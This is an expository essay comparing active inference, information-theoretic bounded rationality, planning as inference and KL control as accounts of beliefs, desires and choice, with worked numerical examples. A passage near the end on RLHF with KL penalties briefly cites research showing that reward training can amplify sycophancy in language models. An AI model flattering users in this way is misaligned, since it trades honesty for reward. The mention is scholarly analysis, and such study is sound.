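If the expectation is an ordinary belief, Bayes' rule leads the agent to give it up. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.95 that it is well fed, and that it feels a hunger pang with probability 0.05 if it is well fed and 0.9 if it isn't. One pang lowers the 0.95 to 0.51, and a second lowers it to 0.06. A stronger prior only delays this. Each pang divides the odds by 18 (if we treat the pangs as independent), so an agent that starts at a million to one will think it is probably hungry after five pangs. Only a prior of exactly 1 would never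 fall, and an agent with that prior would remain certain it was well fed even while it starved.

High precision, the answer that Van de Cruys and colleagues give, would hold the prediction in place. But Yon and colleagues object that precision is zero-sum: more weight on the prediction means less weight on the evidence. The standard formula for combining a prediction with a measurement, when both have bell-shaped errors, shows why:

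$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\pi_p \times \text{prediction} + \pi_e \times \text{measurement}}{\pi_p + \pi_e}$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the precision of the prediction and $\pi_e$ is the precision of the measurement. Suppose the agent predicts a blood sugar of 5 and senses 3. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the measurement, the agent's estimate is 4.8, which is badly wrong about its body. If the measurement has nine times the precision of the prediction, the estimate is 3.2, which is roughly right but so close to the reading that little is left to drive the agent to eat. Whatever the weighting, one number can't serve as both a firm target of 5 and an accurate estimate near 3, but an agent can avoid this problem by storing the two separately.

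Yon and colleagues see the same difficulty in explaining how a person reaches for a mug. On the active inference account of movement, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand that is already on the mug, and reflexes move the hand until the prediction comes true. For this to work, the brain must give little weight to signals that the hand is still somewhere else. Yet people can watch their own reach and correct it when something disturbs it halfway. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the nervous system may not distinguish wants from beliefs, but they deny that the distinction could be missing at every level. Their objection therefore applies to the claim that minds contain only predictions, and not to the account of spinal reflexes.

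Precision also has to change with circumstances, since a person who is both hungry and in danger should deal with the danger first. Junker and colleagues ask what adjusts it. If the agent raises the precision of whatever it wants most, the theory still relies on desire under another name. It also explains a person's choices by assuming a smaller chooser inside the person. A defender of the theory would need to show that the right precisions follow from Bayesian inference alone.

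### Optimism about the future

Another reply is that the expectation concerns the future. Being hungry now is consistent with believing that one will have eaten by this evening, and that belief might prompt a trip to the kitchen. Parr and Friston's generalised free energy works roughly this way, so it gives the agent no reason to falsely remember having eaten.

An agent that builds its preferences into its beliefs risks making wishful forecasts. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) contrasts two ways of giving an agent a goal. The first keeps a truthful model of what each action would lead to and represents the goal as a separate variable. The second, which the work attributes to active inference, biases the model itself so that it predicts a sequence of observations ending at the goal. The agent then infers from that sequence what it must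 do. Suppose the canteen is equally likely to be open or closed, and the agent prefers eating to going hungry by nine to one. If the agent multiplies forecast by preference and rescales, it becomes 90 per cent confident that the canteen will be open, and so underestimates its need to pack a lunch.

Parr and Friston's complexity penalty limits this optimism, but to compute the penalty, an agent must also keep the unbiased prediction for comparison. The agent therefore still has both a truthful forecast and a preference that conflicts with it.

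People do think wishfully, so a theory of the mind should allow for it. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models people who care what they believe. It extends the preference distribution from observations to the agent's own beliefs, and the agent weighs the appeal of a belief against the KL divergence between its old and new beliefs. The agent may end up believing what suits it. But to describe how that happens, the model has to represent what the agent would like to believe separately from what it believed before, which is the separation the critics ask for.

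### Changing one without the other

The philosopher David Lewis wrote that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). For example, a cook can learn that her eggs are old and still like omelettes as much as before, or stop liking omelettes without changing her mind about the eggs. An agent that uses a single state for both beliefs and desires can't change one without changing the other.

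Junker and colleagues describe Klein's version of this argument, which returns to the thirsty agent's prediction that it will drink. The prediction has to resist revision, or a long spell of thirst would count as evidence against it. But the agent also has to abandon the prediction when it learns that the water is contaminated. The agent could add an exception for contaminated water, but it would need others for salt water, somebody else's water and so on, with no obvious end. Klein thinks a Humean agent has an easier time, because it can lower its preference for tap water and leave its other beliefs unchanged.

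The example can be read another way. News of contamination is evidence about what drinking the water will do, so a standard decision theorist would say that the person's beliefs have changed but she still wants to be healthy and hydrated as much as before. A supporter of active inference can say the same if the preference distribution covers health and hydration but not the act of drinking. But that answer requires the agent to revise its beliefs about water while its preferences stay fixed, which is the separation Klein was arguing for.

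Sun and Firestone give a better example, in which a person predicts something she doesn't want. Before a night out, she predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, her prediction should make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, should encourage her. One could reply that deep down she predicts something else. Sun and Firestone answer that this would make people strangely ignorant of their own predictions, and that it doesn't explain why someone who expects a stock market crash does nothing to bring one about.

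Yon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence that people with a drug addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are hard to describe with one kind of state, but they don't show that the brain divides neatly into beliefs and desires. The addict's low expectation is itself a belief about how pleasant the drug will be, so a standard theory with one belief and one utility per outcome doesn't easily explain the compulsion either.

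### Whether two distributions concede the point

Many supporters of active inference would say that these objections do not apply to their theory, because their agents keep the predicted distribution separate from the preference distribution. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) make this defence in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. According to Junker and colleagues' summary, they argue that some terms in expected free energy play the role of desires and have a world-to-mind direction of fit. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, likewise says the theory "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of beliefs and desires.

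Junker and colleagues agree about agents that minimise expected free energy. The standard computer models of such agents store what the agent knows about its world in two tables, the outcome map and the transition map, and its preferred outcomes in a third. An agent that prefers to see red but explores a place where everything is blue will learn to expect blue and still prefer red. It can revise its beliefs to fit the world without changing its desires, or the reverse.

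Storing beliefs and preferences in separate tables isn't enough. If the agent updated its preferences the way it updates its beliefs, by counting how often it had seen each outcome, it would come to prefer blue just because blue was common. Preferences need their own update rule, or they need to stay fixed. Torresan and colleagues note that designers generally have to specify preferences in advance, which keeps them separate from beliefs by default.

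The defence is harder to reconcile with what some of the theory's founders have written. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston on expected free energy: "This replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief." They attribute much of the conflict to vocabulary. In this literature a "belief" is any probability distribution over a set of states, and its direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it. Yon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they would welcome a separation of beliefs from desires, but that theorists had not yet taken steps towards one. Junker and colleagues think that the separation was already there in 2015, when Friston and others introduced expected free energy, and that neither side had noticed.

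Anyone who gives this reply concedes the critics' main point. An agent with a forecast and a separate, stable standard for judging forecasts has beliefs and desires in every sense that the argument from direction of fit requires. So far, whether we record the standard as a utility or as the logarithm of a probability is a matter of notation. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, notes that a reward function can be read as a log prior preference "or vice versa". *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) also treats preference priors as proportional to exponentiated rewards. A theorist who accepts this can no longer claim to have explained wanting in terms of believing, because the wants are an input to the theory, as utilities are in the standard theory.

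The concession doesn't apply to every version of active inference. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) describes the agent's model of the world as itself biased towards valuable states, with no extra variable for value. Generalised free energy also puts the preference inside the model. These versions differ in more than notation, because they imply that wanting an outcome makes an agent expect it more. Researchers could test this by asking people for forecasts as well as watching their choices. The concession also doesn't make every agent with two distributions equivalent to one that maximises expected utility, since information gain can change the choice, as it did for the rat in the maze.

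## The view that goals are utilities weighed against the cost of deliberation

If an agent's wants are an input to the theory anyway, we can leave them as utilities. Information-theoretic bounded rationality does this, and uses a second probability distribution to represent the agent's default, the choice probabilities it would act on without deliberating. Moving further from the default takes more deliberation, so the agent has to weigh what it wants against the cost of deliberation.

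Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, give the example of someone with savings to invest. She can read about the options and ask her bank, but she loses money while she searches, so at some point she has to settle for a satisfactory return. They use physics to quantify the resources that searching takes. Any change in what an agent knows is also a change in some physical system, such as a gas particle in a box. Halving the space available to the particle takes the same amount of work each time, so the total work grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the possibilities have narrowed.

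### What a decision costs

Ortega and colleagues reach the same logarithm without the physics. Suppose a tenant picks flats at random from a long list until she finds one that suits her. If a fraction $p$ of the flats would suit her, she looks at $1/p$ flats on average. Ortega and colleagues impose three conditions on the cost of such a search:

- Dependence on probability alone: the cost is a continuous function of $p$ and of nothing else.
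- Additivity: if she first narrows the list and then searches the shorter list, the two costs add up to the cost of searching for the final target directly.
- Monotonicity: a smaller $p$ means a higher cost.

Say a quarter of the flats are affordable and a fifth of the affordable ones are near her work, so that one flat in 20 is both. By additivity, the cost for 1/20 must equal the cost for 1/4 plus the cost for 1/5. In general, the cost function $f$ must satisfy $f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)$, and together with the other two conditions this leaves only one form:

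$$f(p) = -\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln p$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number, the inverse temperature, that sets how much utility one nat is worth. (In the 2011 paper, the same letter stands for its reciprocal.) The cost is proportional to the logarithm of the number of flats the tenant looks at. With $\alpha = 1$, her costs are 1.386 and 1.609, which add up to 2.996. The number of flats itself would fail the additivity condition, because 4 plus 5 is not 20.

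Additivity is the condition that largely determines the formula, and it has an odd consequence. Going from 1,000 expected viewings to 2,000 costs no more than going from one to two, which is hard to accept if each viewing has to be paid for. Critics also dispute whether the formula measures real computation. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, offer a reason to keep the condition. They break deliberation down into small transfers of probability from less likely options to more likely ones, and many cost formulas rise with every such transfer. Under a broad class of these formulas, an agent can lower the total cost by splitting one decision into stages, but splitting does not lower it under the KL divergence, which is what the logarithm leads to. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the KL divergence may therefore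 represent the part of the cost that no better procedure could remove.

### The free energy functional

To get from searching to choosing, picture the default as an area divided among the options, with option $x$ taking up the share $Q(x)$. (This $Q$ is a distribution over the agent's own choices, and not its forecast of outcomes.) Deliberation keeps part of the area and discards the rest. If a fraction $r(x)$ of option $x$'s share survives, and a fraction $K$ of the whole area survives, the agent's final choice probabilities are $P(x) = Q(x)\,r(x)/K$. Solving for $K$, taking logarithms and averaging over $P$ gives the total cost:

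$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln K = \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\left[-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln r(x)\right]}_{\text{average cost per option}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{\text{KL cost}}$$

The KL cost is a surcharge for not knowing in advance which option the agent will end up with. Ortega and colleagues then define the utility of an option as a constant minus that option's own cost, so an option that keeps more of its default share has a higher utility. Reversing the signs turns the total cost into the free energy functional, which the agent maximises:

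$$F[P] = \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\,U(x)}_{\text{expected utility}} - \frac{1}{\alpha}\underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{\text{information cost}}$$

The functional $F$ does not depend on defining utility by search cost, which will seem backwards to anyone who thinks that agents look for things because they are useful. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, start with an ordinary utility function and cap the information cost. The best policy under the cap also maximises $F$ for some value of $\alpha$, and a tighter cap means a lower $\alpha$.

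The maximum is a Gibbs distribution, a form that comes from statistical physics:

$$P(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}$$

If the default gives every option equal probability, this formula is the softmax function that active inference uses to choose between plans. The formula also has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior and $e^{\alpha U(x)}$ as the likelihood. Gottwald and Braun (2019) show that if the options are hypotheses and each one's utility is its average log-likelihood per observation, the formula is Bayes' rule with $\alpha$ equal to the number of observations.

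Suppose a commuter can go home by train, with a utility of 1, or by bus, with a utility of 0, and that her inverse temperature is 2. If by default she is equally likely to take either, she takes the train with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or 0.881. The information cost is 0.328 nats, equivalent to 0.164 in utility, so the functional is 0.881 − 0.164 = 0.717. Always taking the train would raise the information cost to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and lower the functional to 0.653. An agent that maximises expected utility can never gain by randomising, but this commuter does, because the utility she would gain by always taking the train is smaller than the added information cost.

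Now suppose she has a habit of taking the bus, so that her default is 0.1 for the train and 0.9 for the bus. Her utilities are unchanged, but she takes the train with a probability of only 0.451. An observer who didn't know about the habit might conclude that she slightly prefers the bus.

### What a decision is worth

Putting the Gibbs distribution back into the functional gives the value of facing the decision at all, which Ortega and colleagues call its certainty-equivalent:

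$$F = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln Z$$

With an even default, this is 0.717 for the commuter. If a colleague offers her a lift worth 0.75, she should accept it rather than go to the station and choose between the train and the bus. A perfect maximiser would turn the lift down, because it would be sure to pick the train and get 1. Gottwald and Braun (2019) conclude that an agent choosing between decision problems should compare their certainty-equivalents, which allow for the cost of deliberation. The certainty-equivalent of a later choice then serves as the utility of an earlier one, so the same formula applies to plans with many steps.

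The certainty-equivalent depends on the inverse temperature as follows:

- As $\alpha$ goes to plus infinity, it approaches the utility of the best option, and the agent always chooses a best option. This is ordinary maximisation.
- As $\alpha$ goes to zero, it approaches the average utility under the default, and the agent just follows its default.
- As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the utility of the worst option, and the formula selects a worst option.

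Negative values make little sense for the commuter's own choices, but they are useful when something else makes the choice, such as an opponent or an environment the agent doesn't trust.

### Choosing by sampling

The Gibbs formula seems to require the utility of every option, which is the exhaustive search that a bounded agent can't afford. Ortega and colleagues avoid this with rejection sampling. The agent draws an option at random from its default and accepts it with probability

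$$e^{\alpha[U(x) - U^*]}$$

where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The commuter accepts the train whenever it comes up and accepts the bus with probability $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. The option she ends up with follows the Gibbs distribution exactly, although she never calculates $Z$. With an even default, she needs 1.76 draws on average. (This is $1/K$, the inverse of the fraction of the area that survives.)

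| α | Even default: P(train) | Certainty-equivalent | Expected draws | Bus habit: P(train) | Certainty-equivalent | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.717 | 1.76 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 4.51 |
| 10 | > 0.999 | 0.931 | 2.00 | > 0.999 | 0.770 | 10.00 |

At a moderate inverse temperature, a bad habit therefore leads the commuter to make worse choices and take longer to make them. At a high inverse temperature, she almost always takes the train in the end, but with the bus habit she rejects about nine suggestions first.

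The number of draws depends on how much default probability the good options have, not on how many options there are. If we split the train into 500 seats and the bus into another 500, keep their utilities, and give every seat an equal default probability, the commuter still needs 1.76 draws. Ortega and colleagues ran the sampler on a million policies with a uniform default and utilities following $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. An inverse temperature of 10 requires about 19 draws and yields an average utility of about 0.89. Doubling it to 20 doubles the draws but raises the average utility only to about 0.95.

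This does not make large problems easy. Suppose we add 98 routes as bad as the bus and keep the default even. The commuter now needs 6.9 draws on average, and adding more bad routes would never push this above $e^2$, or about 7.4. But she takes the train only 7 per cent of the time. Her effort stays low because she often accepts a bad route. If she insisted on the single best of a million options, with an even default, she would need a million draws on average.

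The sampler closely resembles Simon's satisficing, and Ortega and colleagues call $U^*$ an aspiration level. However, Simon's house seller could start with any acceptable price and lower it as offers came in. In rejection sampling, $U^*$ must be at least as high as the best available utility, or the choices no longer follow the Gibbs distribution. If the commuter set it at 0, she would accept whatever came up first. If she set it at 2, her choices would follow the Gibbs distribution, but she would need an average of 13 draws instead of 1.76. The agent therefore has to know roughly how good the best option is before finding it. Simon's seller also refuses every offer below her price, while the commuter sometimes accepts the bus.

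The commuter also doesn't need to know that she is trading utility against information. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes an agent that tries to maximise expected utility and runs out of resources. Only an outside observer sees a trade-off, which is meant to avoid a regress of reasoning about the cost of reasoning. Gottwald and Braun (2019) give this picture some support. As $\alpha$ rises from zero, the Gibbs distribution moves away from the default, and every step reduces uncertainty by any of the measures they consider. An agent that followed this path and had to stop early would hold the best distribution for the amount of information it had processed so far.

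### Where a good default comes from

So far the default has been a given, but an agent that faces many similar decisions can improve it. Suppose the train is the better option on 80 per cent of days and the bus on the other 20 per cent, and that the better option is always worth 1 and the worse one 0. The commuter can look up which kind of day it is, but she uses one default for all days. As Gottwald and Braun show in their 2018 paper, the best default is the average of her final choice probabilities over the different days:

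$$Q(x) = \sum_w \rho(w)\, P(x \mid w)$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of each kind of day $w$. The final probabilities in turn depend on the default, so the agent finds the solution by computing them from the current default, averaging them to get a new default, and repeating.

For the commuter, this process settles on a default of 0.894 for the train. She then takes the train on 98 per cent of train days and the bus on 47 per cent of bus days. Her expected utility is 0.881, the same as with an even default, but the average information cost falls from 0.328 nats to 0.135. The entire reduction comes from train days, when her default is already nearly right. On bus days the information cost rises to 0.417 nats because she must move further from her default.

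With the best default, the average information cost equals the mutual information between the situation and the choice, which measures how much an observer could learn about the kind of day by watching what she does:

$$I(W;X) = \sum_{w,x} \rho(w)\,P(x \mid w)\ln\frac{P(x \mid w)}{Q(x)}$$

Economists call the same trade-off rational inattention, a term Christopher Sims introduced to describe how people with limited capacity to process information choose what to ignore. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) lists it among the theories that penalise information processing in the same way. For the commuter, if bus days made up less than about 12 per cent of the total, the best default would be to take the train every day. She would then stop looking up what kind of day it was, because checking every day would be worse for her than an occasional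 bad journey.

To find the best default, she has to know how common each kind of day is. Gottwald and Braun prove in their 2019 paper that if she has to estimate this from experience, the best default averages over the possible frequencies, weighted by their posterior probabilities under Bayes' rule. In this setting, Bayesian learning follows from the aim of limiting deliberation.

A single default has to serve every situation, so dividing the situations among specialists can reduce deliberation further. Gottwald and Braun (2018) compared teams of agents in simulated problems with 20 situations and 20 actions. Each agent could process only a limited amount of information, and each team chose an action in three steps. The best teams were generally hierarchies in which some agents only decided which specialist should act, so each specialist's default could suit a narrow range of situations.

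### Why keep utilities and defaults apart

The same 2018 paper uses these results to argue against storing goals in a prior. An agent can improve its default only because its utilities stay fixed while the default changes. Gottwald and Braun say that active inference combines the two in a single desired prior, so an agent can't adjust one without the other. If the commuter had one distribution with 0.9 on the bus, we could not tell whether she wanted the bus or was just used to it. A new train line would give her a reason to change her habit but not her goal.

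This is a fair criticism of models in which a single preference distribution represents both habits and goals. It doesn't apply to active inference models that represent habits with a separate prior over actions.

KL divergence also plays opposite roles in the two theories. Under the divergence objective, an agent tries to match its outcomes to the preference distribution, and it succeeds completely if they match perfectly. A bounded agent that matches its default perfectly has not deliberated at all, and it may have chosen badly. In principle, we can use this difference to tell the theories apart. Rushing the commuter lowers her inverse temperature and moves her choices towards her default, whatever her utilities are, while giving her more time moves them towards the train.

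A default may contain old goals. Ortega and Braun consider an agent that has already settled on choice probabilities for one set of utilities and then acquires new ones. It should maximise the sum of the old and new utilities, but it gets the same answer by treating its old probabilities as the default and counting only the new utilities. A commuter who once had a good reason to take the bus may keep the habit after the reason has gone, so that her default reflects a past goal that is not part of her current utilities.

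### Distrust

The information cost can also be interpreted as the agent's protection against an adversary. Ortega and Lee prove that maximising the free energy functional is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses its probabilities, and then the adversary subtracts an amount from the utility of each option but incurs a penalty that rises exponentially with that amount. The adversary does best to subtract more from options that the agent has made much more likely than they were by default. At the solution, every option has the same utility after the subtraction. The commuter's adversary subtracts exactly 1 more from the train than from the bus, which leaves her indifferent. On this account, she randomises so that the adversary can't exploit a fixed choice.

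We can apply the same functional to things the agent doesn't control, with a separate inverse temperature for each. Ortega and Braun describe the resulting attitudes. At zero, the agent uses the environment's probabilities unchanged, as in expected utility theory. At positive values it expects favourable outcomes, and at negative values it treats the environment as partly hostile. At minus infinity, it plans for the worst case. When the inverse temperature $\alpha$ is near zero, the certainty-equivalent is roughly the expected utility plus $\alpha/2$ times the variance, so an agent with a slightly negative $\alpha$ prefers the lower-variance gamble when two have the same expected utility.

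Ortega and colleagues use this idea to explain a puzzle described by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. Two boxes each hold 100 balls. The left box has 50 black and 50 white balls, but you don't know the mixture in the right one. You choose a box and win $100 if a ball drawn from it is black. Most people choose the left box. When the experimenter then announces that white will win instead, most people still choose the left box, as Savage did. No single belief about the right box can explain both choices under expected utility theory. Preferring the left box on the first bet implies that you expect fewer than 50 black balls in the right box, and preferring it on the second implies that you expect fewer than 50 white ones.

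In Ortega and colleagues' model, the agent considers all 101 possible mixtures equally likely, but assigns a negative inverse temperature to the step that sets the mixture. If this is −2 and the prize has a utility of 1, the left box is worth 0.5, because its mixture is known, and the right box is worth 0.418, whichever colour wins. The agent therefore chooses the left box both times. Economists who study how to act on a doubtful model use a similar KL term in what they call multiplier preferences.

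The model explains the pattern but doesn't predict who will show it. If the inverse temperature were +2, the right box would be worth 0.582, and Ortega and colleagues accept that someone who knows and trusts the experimenter may prefer that box. The model also makes beliefs harder to separate from desires. The mixtures the agent guards against contain 34 black balls on average when black wins and 66 when white wins, so what it prepares for depends on what it wants, but in the opposite direction to wishful thinking. Its original belief that all the mixtures are equally likely is still the same for both bets, and it would value the two boxes equally if it trusted the experimenter enough to raise the inverse temperature to zero.

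## The view that planning is conditioning on success

The Gibbs formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with exponentiated utility in place of the likelihood. Planning as inference treats exponentiated utility as an actual likelihood. The agent adds a yes/no variable meaning "this went well" to its model, assumes the answer is yes, and infers which actions it took. It therefore treats its goal as evidence, although the success hasn't happened yet.

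### Inferring your own actions

If a friend caught an early flight, you can infer that she probably set an alarm. You can plan your own trip the same way, by assuming you catch tomorrow's flight and inferring what you probably did tonight. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, and computes their posterior given that the agent reaches a goal state within a set number of steps. *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) objects that someone has to pick the number of steps arbitrarily, and that the most probable sequence of actions need not have the highest expected reward.

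A single goal state also leaves no room for outcomes that are merely better or worse. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, handles these by giving each step its own success variable, which is more likely to be true when the reward $r$ is higher:

$$P(\text{success} \mid s, a) = e^{r(s,a)}$$

A probability can't exceed one, so this requires rewards of zero or less. If the rewards have a maximum, we can subtract it from all of them without affecting the inference. Now let $\tau$ be a trajectory, a whole sequence of states and actions, and let $R(\tau)$ be its total reward. If every step succeeds, Bayes' rule gives

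$$P(\tau \mid \text{success}) \propto P(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)}$$

where $P(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability for an agent that picks its actions at random. When every action has a certain result, $P(\tau)$ is the same for all the trajectories the agent could follow, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. The best plan is then the most probable one.

The agent can work backwards from the last step, computing for each state and action the probability that everything goes well from there on, so it doesn't have to list the trajectories. The logarithm of this probability behaves like the value function of ordinary planning, except that a soft maximum over actions replaces the hard one.

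### Optimism about luck

The method goes wrong when results depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or gamble on a one-in-ten chance of 5 and otherwise get nothing. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the sure reward. An agent that conditions on success compares the expected values of $e^r$ instead, which are $e^1 \approx 2.7$ for the sure reward and $0.1 \times e^5 + 0.9 \times e^0 \approx 15.7$ for the gamble. If the two actions started out equally likely, the agent gambles with probability 0.85.

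The inference also changes what the agent believes about the lottery. Given that it gambles and that things go well, it assigns a probability of 0.94 to winning. That would be sensible if the agent had learned that a past gamble went well, but this gamble hasn't happened yet, and wanting it to go well doesn't improve the odds.

According to Levine, the agent plans as if it could change the world's probabilities, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. In the lottery, raising the chance of winning from 0.10 to 0.94 brings the expected reward to 4.714 but incurs a KL divergence penalty of 1.958 nats. Subtracting the penalty leaves 2.756 (the logarithm of 15.7), far more than the sure reward of 1. Ortega and Braun's agent would assign the lottery the same certainty-equivalent if the inverse temperature expressing its trust in the environment were 1.

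*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) identifies a related fault in the Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of past behaviour and acts by conditioning on a high total reward. If we conditioned such a model on a reward of 5 in this example, it would always gamble, because only gambling produced a reward of 5 in the records.

Toussaint and Storkey avoid the problem by making the probability of success proportional to the reward itself, without the exponential. If a reward of 5 means certain success, the sure reward of 1 succeeds with probability 0.2 and the gamble with probability 0.1, so the two options rank as they do by expected reward. For rewards spread over time, they treat the episode as stopping at a random step and count only the reward at that step. If the episode stops at step $T$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$, the probability of success is proportional to the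 expected total reward, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The policy most likely to succeed is therefore the one with the highest expected discounted reward.

The agent needs more than one round of inference to find that policy. It computes the probability of success under its current policy, switches to better actions, and repeats. Toussaint and Storkey show that, with exact inference, this is effectively policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm.

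### Holding the world's chances fixed

Levine keeps the exponential and restricts the inference instead. His agent looks for the distribution over trajectories that comes closest to the posterior while leaving the world's transition probabilities as they are. Only the policy $\pi$ can change, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

which is expected reward plus the entropy of its own choices. The gamble is worth 0.5 again, and the agent takes the sure reward with probability 0.62. It still gambles 38 per cent of the time because the objective rewards variety in its actions. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the 0.62 to 0.993. Without the repair, the same multiplication would make the agent almost certain to gamble.

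The repair works, but it weakens the claim that planning is just conditioning. Levine calls it "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" and justifies it as a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior with a simpler family of distributions. Normally, a richer family gives a better approximation and so a better answer. Here, a richer family would let the agent change its beliefs about luck again, and it would go back to gambling. The restriction is justified because the agent controls its actions and not the lottery.

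Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, conclude that planning is a distinct type of inference. Earlier authors had used the same model to ask, for example, which trajectory is most probable or which fixed sequence of actions is most likely to succeed. These questions suit a predictable world, but when outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence can't respond to what happens along the way. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues instead maximise over policies, which can respond, and value each one by its certainty-equivalent. The inverse temperature sets how willing the agent is to take risks. At an inverse temperature of 1, the gamble is worth 2.756, as before, but at 0.1 it is worth only 0.629. The agent always takes the option with the highest value, so at a low inverse temperature it reliably picks the sure reward.

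They tested this on 5,000 small decision problems with random rules and an all-or-nothing reward at the end. Their approximate algorithm chose better actions than exact versions of the older methods in the noisiest problems, but worse ones in nearly predictable problems. In a separate test, the agent could give up some reward to change its world so that it would need to react less to events. The new planner declined and earned a reward of 1, while a planner based on fixed action sequences accepted and earned 0.33, even though it could replan at every step.

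Researchers in active inference now use the repair too. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) constrain their agent's beliefs about transitions to match its model's predictions, because otherwise the agent would favour plans that rely on luck to reach the goal.

### Paying to push the world

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) develops *KL control*, in which the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. Without control, the system follows its passive dynamics, $p(s' \mid s)$, as when a boat drifts at random. The cost of each step is $q(s)$, which depends on the current state, plus the KL divergence of the agent's chosen probabilities from the passive ones.

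Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin with a penalty of 1 for heads and none for tails. Leaving the coin alone gives an average penalty of 0.5. Forcing it to land tails carries a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693, which is worse than doing nothing. The best choice is to reduce the chance of heads to 0.27, for a total penalty of 0.380, of which 0.111 comes from changing the probabilities. This is the Gibbs solution with the passive dynamics as the default.

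Todorov shows that the probability of a trajectory under optimal control is also a Bayesian posterior. The passive dynamics supply the prior, and $e^{-q(s)}$ supplies the likelihood at each state. Conditioning on success gives the right answer here because the agent can improve its odds, and the penalty for doing so is exactly the one the inference assumes. If the gambler in the earlier example could rig her lottery for a penalty of 1.958 nats, she would be right to gamble.

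The formulation also makes planning easier to compute. Let $v(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$ onwards, and define its desirability as $z(s) = e^{-v(s)}$. Then

$$z(s) = e^{-q(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, z(s')$$

This equation is linear and can be solved without searching for the best action in every state, which an ordinary planner has to do. Todorov used it to approximate shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, about five times faster than with standard dynamic programming.

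This kind of agent also prefers situations that leave room for error. Suppose it must reach a goal on the next step and has four equally likely passive moves. If two of them lead to the goal, the penalty for departing from its passive behavior is 0.693. If only one does, the penalty is 1.386.

The theory's main limitation is that it requires control and chance to be able to produce the same transitions. The agent can make an unlikely event likely, but it can't cause an event that would never happen by itself, and the theory can't represent disturbances that the agent has no power to counteract. The lottery is one such disturbance for anyone who can't control the draw. The penalty for control also depends on the noise, so it is large when the agent steers a system that rarely strays by itself.

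Language models are the literature's current example of this kind of trade-off. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to write text that earns a high reward, with a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for KL divergence from the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the ideal result is a posterior, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. If the base model is polite 10 per cent of the time, politeness earns a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained model is polite 45 per cent of the time, by the same calculation as for the commuter with the bus habit. Without the penalty, the ideal model would produce only its highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When the model writes the whole text itself, optimism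 about luck isn't a problem, because the inference changes only the model's own choices. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends the result to rewards from automatic checks of correctness, but adds that practical algorithms are not guaranteed to reach the ideal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) questions whether the result holds when developers stop training early instead of applying a penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same formula to show that ideal training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exponentiated reward in the base model's output.

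### Evidence or prior

Active inference puts the goal in a prior over outcomes. One consequence, as Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) formulate it in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, is that the agent's model of the world is biased towards the goal. Control as inference, the usual name for Levine's scheme, does not need this bias because it uses a separate variable for success.

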